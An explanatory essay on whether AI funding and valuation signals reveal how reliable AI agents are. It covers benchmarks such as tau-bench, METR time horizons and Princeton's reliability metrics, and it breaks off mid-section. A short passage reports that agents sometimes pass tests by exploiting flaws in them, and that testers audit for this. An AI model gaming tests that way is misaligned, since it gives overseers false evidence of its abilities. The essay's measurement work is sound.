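# Investor and startup sentiment as evidence about the reliability of AI agents

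## What market signals are and what they are meant to show

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes a series of actions with software tools to complete a task. A chatbot might suggest a holiday itinerary, while an agent would also book the flight and the hotel (Goldman, 2025, *From OpenAI to Nvidia, researchers agree*). Companies sell agents for programming, office work and customer service, and investors have put billions of dollars into the firms that build them. Forecasters, customers and journalists often take that money as a sign that agents now work well enough to run without supervision. Testing that inference requires distinguishing capability from reliability, and assisted use from unattended use.

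### Capability and reliability

An AI agent might issue refunds for an online shop. When a customer asks for her money back, the agent finds her order, reads the shop's returns policy, asks her to confirm, and calls a software tool that sends the money to her card. It can go wrong at any of these steps, and a mistake at the last one costs somebody money.

Sierra, a startup that sells customer service agents, turned this kind of job into a public test. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop with 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and a language model plays the customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and also exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent must tell her what each choice would save and then carry out the better one. A program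 scores the agent only on whether the final order database matches the single correct end state and whether the agent told her both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass even if it breaks the shop's policy by making the return without asking for confirmation.

Capability is whether an agent can complete a task, and testers usually report it as an average success rate. Reliability is how dependably the agent completes the task across repeated runs, small changes in conditions and real use. In 2024, the best model that Yao and colleagues tested in the shop, GPT-4o, succeeded on about 61% of single attempts but had only about a 25% chance of getting the same task right eight times out of eight. Current models do far better, so the scores themselves are only of historical interest, but the gap between them illustrates the difference between capability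 and reliability.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, split reliability into four parts, which they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Applied to refunds, they come out roughly as follows:

- Consistency: the same request gets the same decision on Monday and on Tuesday.
- Robustness: the agent copes when the payment system times out, or when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".
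- Predictability: the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to whether it has got the case right.
- Safety, in a narrow sense: when the agent does fail, the damage is small.

An average success rate does not show which requests an agent will get wrong or what kind of errors it will make. Two agents may each handle 90% of requests correctly, with one failing only on orders paid with gift cards and the other failing at random. A shop can use the first agent if it sends gift-card orders to its staff, but it cannot route around the second agent's failures in the same way. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, Rabanser and colleagues found large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. In their customer service tests, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common kind of violation for every model.

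### Assisted and unattended use

How reliable a shop's agent needs to be depends on whether a person checks its work before it takes effect. In assisted use, the agent drafts a refund and an employee approves it, while in unattended use the agent issues the refund itself. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because programmers review what they produce. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable for unattended use.

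Air Canada's chatbot is an early example of the unattended kind. It made up a refund policy in a conversation with a customer, and the airline had to pay back $880 after arguing that it was not responsible for the bot (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). An employee who read the message before it was sent would probably have caught the mistake.

Many customer service agents settle easy requests themselves and pass hard ones to staff. This is mostly not assisted use, because no person checks the requests the agent keeps. Reliability therefore depends largely on how well the agent can tell which cases it will get wrong.

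If average accuracy is high enough, the pattern of an agent's failures might stop mattering. In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of an earlier version of the research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that for unsupervised, high-stakes work they would want 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before they stopped worrying about that pattern. At 99.9%, a shop with a million refund requests a year would still get a thousand wrong. Whether refunds count as high stakes is for the shop to decide, and plenty of shops would accept that number of errors.

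### The signals, in the order a forecaster meets them

A market signal is any public sign of what investors, companies or customers expect or want. For a new refund agent, these signals tend to arrive in a rough order.

| Signal | Who produces it | What that party gains |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | The company selling the agent | Attention, sign-ups and early users |
| Company claim | The seller, its technology supplier or a proud customer | Sales, recruits and a better story for investors |
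| Funding round | The startup and its investors | Cash for the startup, a stake for the investors |
| Valuation | The same parties, by negotiation | The startup sells fewer shares per dollar raised; earlier investors can report a gain |
| Revenue | The seller, from customers' payments | Evidence of demand to show the next investor |
| Adoption survey | Consultancies, software vendors and pollsters | Publicity, and often leads for their own services |
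| Share price | Traders in listed companies | Profit from being right sooner than others |

Most of these parties benefit when the signal looks good. Traders are a partial exception because they can also profit by betting that a price will fall.

A company may launch a product well before anyone outside the company can use it. On 17 November 2026 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced a personal assistant that would handle purchases, returns and restaurant bookings, and opened a waitlist for it (*From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026). The announcement is good evidence of what Klarna wants to sell, but weak evidence of how often the assistant handles returns correctly. Goldman reports that at a conference in August 2025, Ed Chi of Google DeepMind stressed how wide the gap was between agents' performance in curated demonstrations and what real working conditions require.

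Company claims about AI agents range from specific figures to allegedly baseless promises. Fin, which sells customer service agents, reported an average resolution rate of 67% in its funding announcement, *We just raised $250M to build the Customer Agent*. A reader would need to know what Fin counts as a resolution to interpret that figure. In August 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed a complaint alleging that Air AI advertised a "conversational AI" that could replace human customer service representatives and misrepresented how well its services performed. Air AI settled, and the FTC's proposed order includes an $18 million judgment, most of it suspended because the company and its operators cannot pay.

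Funding, valuation and revenue figures often appear together. In *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026), published on 23 November, Sierra announced that it was raising $1.75 billion at a valuation of $30 billion. A valuation is the value of a whole company implied by the price paid for new shares, so buyers of about 6% of Sierra set the figure for all of it. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents* that this was almost double the valuation six months earlier. Sierra also reported more than $400 million in annual recurring revenue. This is a form of run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue, often one month's, scaled up to a full year. Sierra lists sixteen customers founded before 1900, including JPMorganChase and HSBC, and responds to the worry that AI is a bubble by pointing to how fast such old and regulated companies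 are adopting it. The post gives no figure for how often Sierra's agents get a task right.

Adoption surveys help because they ask buyers instead of sellers, but buyers also have mixed motives. In an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives that Ivanova describes, 64% said the risk of falling behind drove them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood their value. Only one project in four had delivered its promised return. Adoption could therefore be high even when many projects fall short of expectations.

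Share prices come last because only listed companies have them. Those companies now include a five-year-old AI lab whose stock market debut in November 2026 was, according to Sierra, the biggest in history.

### The question to ask of a signal

A forecaster needs a question whose answer can later be checked. "Does Sierra's funding mean that agents work?" is too vague, because "work" could mean almost anything. Any market signal is useful only if it changes the probability of a specific, measurable result once existing measurements are known.

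A named result might read: by the end of 2027, an independent tester will report an agent that handles at least 95% of a fixed set of refund requests correctly on every one of five attempts. Call this result R, the measurements already published M, and the signal S. The signal is informative about R if

P(R | M, S) ≠ P(R | M),

that is, if a forecaster who has read all the test results should still change the estimate on hearing the news. (How large the change should be is a separate calculation.)

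The condition on M matters because investors also read benchmark results. Suppose a new model does very well on refund tests in March and a startup that uses it raises money in April. The funding and the performance are connected, but a forecaster who raised or lowered their forecast in March would be counting the same evidence twice if they changed it again in April, unless the investors knew something more than the test results.

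### Tracking, running ahead and lagging

A market signal tracks measured performance when the two rise and fall together over time. It runs ahead when it implies a level that measured performance reaches only later, or never. It lags when performance has improved but the signal does not yet reflect the improvement.

Lags can arise simply because a private company gets a new valuation only when it sells shares. Sierra's May valuation therefore stood until November, however its agents performed in between. Revenue tracks performance more closely where the seller charges by result, as Sierra does for a resolved problem or a paid insurance claim. Even then, revenue follows the number of successes and is a poor measure of failures, and it will grow if a customer sends more requests to an agent that has not improved.

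Klarna's earlier customer service assistant is the usual example of a company moving too fast with AI, but its record is more mixed than its reputation. *Klarna*, a customer story published by OpenAI, which supplied the model, reports that the assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. It could manage refunds and returns, did work equivalent to that of 700 full-time agents, and matched human agents on customer satisfaction, according to the same page. Klarna had its own reasons to publicise these results in February 2024, when it was reportedly considering a stock market listing (Fortune, 2024). Fifteen months later, its chief executive said that too much attention to cost had led to "lower quality", and the company began recruiting people again.

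The reversal was smaller than it sounded. Ivanova reports that the new scheme had two freelance agents at that point, and that Klarna still described itself as "AI-first". Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the bot, found that it recited documents accurately and handed him to a person quickly. So the claim about the share of chats may well have been true, but many people went beyond the evidence and inferred from it that software could now do the whole job as well as the staff. To classify a signal, a forecaster has to write down the level of performance it is supposed to imply, which most signals don't specify.

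### Three views of what investors know

People who disagree about market signals usually disagree about what the investment is based on. Three starting views are common, and each has some merit.

One view is that investors learn early how reliable AI agents are because they see private data. Before buying shares in a company that sells refund agents, an investor can ask for error logs, counts of reversed refunds and the customer renewal rate. Existing shareholders may see such figures every quarter. Sierra reports that all its previous lead investors are putting in more money, which on this view is stronger evidence than money from a new investor. If the view is right, insiders should invest more before outside tests show that the agents have improved.

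Investors' access depends on the company's honesty and their own diligence. US prosecutors allege that Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, raised more than $40 million by telling investors that its AI completed purchases without human intervention. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent", and contractors in a Philippine call center placed the orders by hand. A dashboard displayed the real rate, but Saniger allegedly restricted access to it. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a law firm's client alert, adds that he allegedly claimed a success rate of 93% to 97% and had staff prioritize investors' own orders to make sure they went smoothly. Saniger has pleaded not guilty. One alleged fraud doesn't show that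 investors are usually misled, but it suggests that forecasters should try to verify that investors checked a company's claims rather than assume they did.

A more sceptical view is that investors pay for hope and copy each other. A venture fund can lose only what it puts in, while a winner may return many times the stake, so paying a high price for an unlikely success can be rational. A one-in-ten chance of a company worth $300 billion would justify a valuation of roughly $30 billion today, leaving aside the wait, even if the company is worthless in the other nine cases. Fear of missing the winner can then push prices up quickly. When the customer support startup Decagon tripled its valuation in January 2026, Bloomberg Government's *AI Customer Support Startup Decagon Valued at $4.5 Billion* (2026) called the deal the latest sign of "feverish investor demand". If this view is right, funding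 rounds should cluster in time and raise valuations for strong and weak products alike. Its weakness is that copying can carry information. If the first investor studied the refund logs, those who copy that investor are indirectly relying on the logs too.

The remaining view is that investors price commercial value competently, but that commercial value is different from reliability. It depends partly on the people running the company. *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2016) found that venture capitalists rate the management team as more important than the product or technology when they choose investments. An unreliable product can also be worth a lot. Suppose, with invented figures, that a refund request costs $5 for a person to handle and $1 for an agent, and that the agent wrongly pays out $40 on each of two requests in every hundred. Over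 a hundred requests, the shop saves $400 in handling costs and loses $80 in wrong payments. It would break even at ten wrong payments in a hundred.

The lowest accuracy Rabanser and colleagues would accept for unsupervised high-stakes work corresponds to an error rate of 0.1%, and an error rate of 2% is twenty times that. The shop would still be right to buy the agent, and investors would be right to value the company that sells it. Price is more closely connected to reliability when mistakes are more expensive. If a wrong payment cost $400 instead of $40, the same agent would lose the shop money, and a forecaster could learn much more from its sales about how often it fails.

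## Choosing a measure of reliability

Checking the claim that "agents are becoming reliable" requires choosing a measure of reliability. Several measures capture more than the average success rate does, but each covers a different aspect of reliability, so the same agent can look dependable on one and erratic on another.

### Repeated attempts

If an agent attempts the same task k times, pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. When k is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. As k grows, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises, so a seller who wants the agent to look reliable will quote pass@k.

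Suppose two agents each average 90% on a test. The erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, independently on each attempt. The patchy agent always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and never succeeds on the tenth.

| Agent | Average | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 90% | almost 100% | 0.9^10, or about 35% |
| Patchy | 90% | 90% | 90% |

These two agents are the extreme cases. If attempts at a given task are independent, pass^k for a given average success rate is lowest when every task is equally hard for the agent, and highest when the agent either always succeeds or always fails at each task. So if a forecaster knows only that an agent averages 90%, its pass^10 could be anywhere from 35% to 90%.

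Both agents get about a hundred of a thousand different requests wrong, so which is better depends on whether anyone can tell when an agent has failed. If failures are obvious, as when a program won't run, the erratic agent is better because its owner can try again. If failures are hard to see, as when a customer receives slightly too much money, trying again doesn't help. The patchy agent is better in that case if its failures follow a pattern the shop can spot, as with the gift-card orders earlier. Pass@k is therefore a suitable measure when there is an easy and dependable way to check the work, and pass^k is suitable when there isn't.

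Testers have to estimate both from a limited number of runs. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, run each task n times, count the c runs that succeed, and compute

pass^k = the average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If an agent succeeds on eight runs out of ten, there are 45 possible pairs of runs and 28 pairs in which both succeeded, so the task contributes 28/45, or 62%, to pass^2. One agent they describe, which operates a desktop computer, had a pass@10 of about 78% and a pass^10 of about 36%. On roughly 42% of the tasks, then, it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

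Some of that inconsistency came from the instructions. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the tasks to state what counted as success, an agent built on GPT-5 rose from 45% to 58% on pass^3. A vague instruction has several sensible readings, and the agent may choose a different one each time while the scoring program accepts only one. Customers write vague requests too, which can cause the same inconsistency in real use. Still, a forecaster should check how clear a test's instructions are before comparing its pass^k with another test's.

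### Time horizons

Pass^k also depends on how hard the tasks are, and 90% on easy tasks may be worth less than 50% on hard ones. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, puts difficulty on a common scale by measuring how long tasks take skilled humans. An agent's time horizon is the task length, on this scale, at which it is predicted to succeed at a stated rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation, which has four steps.

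1. People do the tasks against the clock. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours.
2. The agent attempts each task several times, typically six to eight, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.
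3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The predicted success rate on a task of length t is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where β sets how steeply the curve falls.
4. METR reads off the length at which the curve crosses the chosen success rate p. That length is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). At 50% the bracket equals 1, so the 50% horizon is simply h, and at 80% the bracket equals ¼.

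A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, although it is often misread as the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt in the mixed third had a 50% chance of success, the agent's pass^6 would be about 34%. An agent with the same time horizon but a 50% chance of success on every one of these tasks would have a pass^6 below 2%.

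A shop or a hospital will want a much higher success rate than 80%, so it is tempting to push the curve further. Take Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, whose 50% and 80% horizons were about 12 hours and 70 minutes. The ratio of the two fixes the slope:

70 / 720 = (1/4)^(1/β), so 1/β ≈ 1.68.

The 99% horizon is then

720 minutes × (1/99)^1.68 ≈ 0.32 minutes, or about 19 seconds.

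Taken literally, these figures mean that the agent could do half of all software tasks that take a person 12 hours, but would not be 99% reliable on tasks that take a person half a minute. METR does not report such figures, for good reasons.

One is that the answer comes almost entirely from the shape of the curve. With only two adjustable numbers, the curve cannot fit its top and bottom separately, so even the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. In a technical note, METR tried changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, and the 80% horizon rose to over two hours. Putting nine hours and two hours into the formula above gives a 99% horizon of nearly four minutes, more than ten times the earlier answer. This happens because the logistic curve implies near-certain success on very short tasks,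 so a few odd failures there flatten the whole curve.

Measuring a 99% horizon directly would take far more tasks than METR has. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) estimated that it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. This fits simple arithmetic, since an agent that fails 1% of the time will complete 300 tasks without failing only about 5% of the time, so a clean run of that length is decent evidence that the true failure rate is lower. The share of faulty tasks would have to be far below 1%. If 2% were broken, every agent would top out at 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time.

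METR still expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends look alike. That is plausible, but a similar rate of growth doesn't tell us how long those horizons are.

The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data with a more flexible curve and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for AI. An advance from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. Any extrapolation from 70 minutes down to 19 seconds crosses this range, where a tiny change in the success rate changes the horizon greatly.

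### Separating reliability from accuracy

Pass^k and time horizons both rise when an agent becomes more capable, even if it becomes no steadier. Rabanser and colleagues wanted scores that would isolate the steadiness, and devised twelve metrics across their four dimensions of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The simplest is outcome consistency:

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²,

where T is the number of tasks, p is the agent's success rate on one task, and the sum runs over all tasks. With five runs per task, an agent that succeeds every time scores 1 on that task. Four successes out of five give 0.36 and three give 0.04. No successes at all also give 1, because the agent is perfectly consistent at failing.

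That last result is deliberate, but it means the score should always be reported with accuracy. A refund agent that wrongly rejected every customer would get a perfect score. Given enough runs, the patchy agent described earlier would score 1 and the erratic one 0.64. With only five runs per task, the score can make an erratic agent look more consistent than it is. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run should score zero, but would average about 0.2 because it would get the same result in four or all five runs of some tasks by chance.

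| Dimension | What the testers do | How they score it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run each task five times | Outcome consistency, averaged with the similarity of the agent's actions and of its costs from run to run |
| Robustness | Reword instructions, change data formats, make tools fail with 20% probability | Accuracy under the change divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Ask the agent afterwards how confident it is | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
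| Safety | Use a language model to look for broken rules | 1 minus the share of tasks with violations times their average severity |

An agent can score well on predictability even if its confidence doesn't help decide which requests to pass to staff. For example, an agent that reports 90% confidence on every request, and gets 90% of them right, is perfectly calibrated and scores a respectable 0.91 by the formula in the table, but its confidence is the same for easy and hard requests. Rabanser and colleagues also report discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. This agent would get 0.5, the same as guessing. For a customer service agent, discrimination is probably the most useful of the twelve measures.

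The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide its worst failures, which are rare. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look almost perfect. They treat any decline in safety as a violation of a separate, hard constraint.

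Even the safety score can hide this problem. The study gives a low-severity violation a weight of 0.25 and a high-severity one a weight of 1, so an agent that commits one high-severity violation in a hundred tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits four low-severity violations. A buyer would do better to count high-severity violations directly.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that these choices are subjective, and that two tests, each with a single way of connecting the models to their tools, cover a small part of what agents do. A good score on one metric could also matter much less in some jobs than in others. For example, an agent that takes the same steps in the same order each time is easier to audit, but that consistency has little value in creative work.

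### How measures go wrong

A test with errors in its answer key can penalise an agent for being right. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench*, a customer service test, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. Accuracy rose significantly on the clean tasks. Predictability did too, since an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident when the key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve. That makes sense, because an agent that fails a broken task every time is still consistent, so repeating a test will not reveal its errors.

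Tests also run out of hard tasks. METR's suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and by May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. A few tasks can change such an estimate. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the horizon dropped from just under 12 hours to a little over seven, almost entirely because this removed strong results on a few optimisation problems.

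The human times are uncertain too. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that stretches all task lengths by the same factor does not change the growth rate. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, however, and this bias, which ErnestScribbler could not test, might still affect the growth rate. Forecasts about the trend are therefore more reliable than forecasts that a particular model will pass a particular number of hours.

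METR has since added much longer tasks, but its November update still warns that capabilities are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

Agents sometimes pass a test by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the work. METR searches for such runs with language models and keywords, then has several people review the suspicious ones and correct the scores. Pass^k doesn't catch this, because an agent that exploits the flaw on every run will look perfectly reliable. A published score is more trustworthy when the tester explains how it audited the successes as well as the failures.

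The hardest problem to fix is that test tasks are cleaner than real ones. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria that a program can check, while most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that nobody has fully written down. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of a program checking part of it. Companies can also train their models on anything a program can grade. METR notes that a gradable test would have to be more realistic than the labs' own training exercises to avoid overstating the models' abilities at all.

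Using human judges partly avoids this problem. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one of METR's newer tasks, in which models design evaluations and METR's researchers grade them. Human grading is slower, though, and leaves more room for disagreement about what deserves a pass.

The size of the gap between tests and real work is debatable. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons projected from benchmark scores with the horizon OpenAI's agents achieved on its staff's own research tasks. The projected horizons were about 33 times as long. Part of that ratio may be an artefact, because Naam converted a general index of AI capability into time horizons, which introduces errors. Naam also addresses the objection that real work may include tasks nobody could complete. If more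 than a fifth of the tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon. Still, the errors METR describes in its 80% figures are mostly factors of two or less, and several would have to compound in the same direction to account for a factor of 33.

The obvious remedy is to measure real work directly, as OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) attempts to do. Even then, a single average can mislead. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, but that their success rate ranged from 79% on checking training runs to 25% on writing the code that serves models. A manager who relied on the 46% would underestimate the agents at checking training runs and overestimate them at writing serving code.

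### A procedure for choosing

Most of the steps are the same for assisted and unattended use, but the choice of score is not.

1. Write down the task, who will send the requests, and everything that counts as success, including the rules the agent must not break.
2. For assisted use, start with the average success rate on a first attempt, then add the time a person needs to check and repair the output. Pass@k is fair if the checker can easily recognise a good attempt. Count the errors that get past the checker separately.
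3. For unattended use, take pass^k on realistic requests, with the average beside it. If the agent hands some cases to staff, ask what share it keeps and how often it is wrong on those. Set a separate limit on severe errors.
4. Match the size of the test to the claim. About 300 sound tasks without a failure will support a success rate of 99%, and 99.9% takes about 3,000.
5. Find out who checked the answer key, who audited the passes, and how the tasks differ from the real job.

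Time horizons are best used only to measure how fast capability is growing, and they are a poor guide to whether a particular shop can stop checking its agent's refunds.

The refund forecast proposed earlier is about pass^5, since it sets a threshold of 95% over five attempts. As it stands, it could easily be settled by accident. On a test with 26 tasks, an agent that misses one scores 96% and an agent that misses two scores 92%, so a dispute over one answer could decide the outcome. With 300 tasks, the margin of error around 95% shrinks to about 2.5 percentage points either way. A better version would predict that by the end of 2027, an independent tester will report a pass^5 of at least 95% on at least 300 refund requests taken from real customer messages, after people have checked both the answer key and the successful runs, and with no wrong payment above $500.

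## What measurements show about agents from 2024 to 2026

Agents became much more capable between 2024 and 2026, but whether they also became more reliable depends on the measure. Newer agents generally fail less often than older ones on the same task. However, on tasks at the limit of their ability, they are about as erratic as older agents were on tasks at the limit of theirs. They have also improved only unevenly at telling whether they have failed or succeeded.

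### Longer tasks

METR's time horizons provide the longest record. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and reported that the 50% horizon of the best models had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and retested 14 models. The table shows some of the results and a later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that Cotra reported.

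| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
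| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The horizon grew about two-hundredfold in three years, so it clearly increased even allowing for the widest interval. The intervals also overstate the uncertainty about which of two models is better, because the models attempted mostly the same tasks.

The growth rate is less certain. METR put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161. The old set of tasks had given 165 days, so changing the tasks alone shortened the doubling time by a fifth. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%. Counting only models since 2024, the doubling time was 89 days. ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty in the human times barely changes the doubling time, but the choice of tasks evidently matters more. METR had timed people on only five of the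 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

METR then found a mistake in its statistical model. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed older ones less. The estimate for Opus 4.6 includes the correction, but the other rows predate it, so the last step in the table was probably a little larger than it looks.

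More recent figures fit the trend. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November update found that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. A 12-hour horizon in February, doubling every 131 days, would have reached 40 hours by late September.

Forecasters have missed in both directions. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours, a full work week. The scenario *AI 2027* put the 80% horizon at about four hours by the end of 2025, as a reader pointed out in a discussion started by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Opus 4.6, released a few weeks after that date, had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

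The 80% horizon has still grown quickly. tdo relayed METR's figures as 20 minutes for o3 and 25 minutes for GPT-5. An increase from 25 to 70 minutes in six months is a doubling about every four months, although the earlier figures come from the smaller set of tasks.

The 80% horizon has not caught up with the 50% horizon, however. In the estimates METR published at the time, the 50% horizon was 4.6 times as long as the 80% horizon for o3, 5.5 times as long for GPT-5, and about ten times as long for Opus 4.6. If agents were becoming steadier as well as more capable, this ratio should have shrunk. The jump to ten may be an accident of a few failures on short tasks, since the ratio falls to 4.5 or less in the variation, described earlier, in which METR counted all of those attempts as successes. The three ratios therefore give no sign that agents have become steadier, and are only weak evidence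 that they have become less steady.

### Steadiness on the same task

In the broadest study of repeated attempts, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton gave 15 models 26 customer service tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that requires web browsing, file handling and reasoning over several steps. Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of model releases, but reliability improved only slightly overall, with a moderate gain in customer service and barely any on GAIA.

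The newest models in the study show the same pattern. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from 2026, were noticeably more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. The tracker gives detailed scores for all 15 agents, three of which appear in the table below.

| Measure | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent | Agent with the best overall reliability |
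|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | 74.6% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy kept when instructions are reworded | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The discrimination row matters most for a shop that wants its agent to pass difficult cases to staff. The most accurate agent scored 0.54, slightly below the least accurate agent and close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Its stated confidence was also of little use on the squared-gap measure described earlier. It scored 0.81, but an agent that succeeds 80% of the time could score 0.84 by reporting 80% confidence on every task.

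Calibration improved a lot because older models were very overconfident. Discrimination also generally improved in customer service, which is encouraging for agents that handle refunds. It did not improve on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. One agent's discrimination score of 0.75 shows that better discrimination is possible, but a buyer can't assume that a more accurate agent will have it.

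Outcome consistency looks almost flat in the table partly because it dips between the least and most accurate agents. The least accurate agent is consistent mainly because it keeps failing the same tasks, while the most accurate one keeps passing the same tasks. The ten agents with accuracies between 27% and 72% had consistency scores from 0.55 to 0.73, and the four most accurate agents scored from 0.81 to 0.87. As an agent improves from failing most tasks to passing most of them, it will usually go through a stage of passing many of them only some of the time.

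Pass^2, the chance of succeeding twice in two attempts, separates the two cases. With five runs per task it follows from the published scores:

pass^2 = A − (5/16) × (1 − C),

where A is accuracy and C is outcome consistency. It comes to about 10% for the least accurate agent and 75% for the most accurate. Someone who needs the right result every time would notice an enormous improvement that the consistency score almost entirely misses.

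The overall score also makes progress look small because even weak agents do well on parts of it; every agent scored at least 0.84 on robustness, for example. The lowest-scoring agent fell 0.31 short of a perfect overall score of 1, and the highest-scoring agent fell 0.13 short, so whether the gain looks small depends partly on how it is presented.

The remaining weaknesses matter for work with customers, who may phrase a refund request in an unusual way. When the testers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the four most accurate agents lost between 10% and 16% of their accuracy, compared with at most 5% when the testers simulated tool failures.

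Princeton's results have also needed corrections. An error in the original consistency formula gave a score of zero to any task on which the five runs disagreed, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored 0 instead of 0.36. The researchers also blocked three ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including online copies of the test. Another error had made agents fail every task with an Excel file, and those repeated failures would have looked like perfect consistency. The published results include these fixes.

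They can't make up for the small number of customer service tasks. If an agent's true accuracy is 80% and it either always passes or always fails each task, it could easily score from 65% to 95% on a sample of 26 tasks, so differences of a few percentage points between agents mean very little.

A study of agents that operate a desktop computer is somewhat more encouraging about their consistency. The agent mentioned earlier, with a pass@10 of about 78% and a pass^10 of about 36%, used GPT-5. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also compared several models over three runs.

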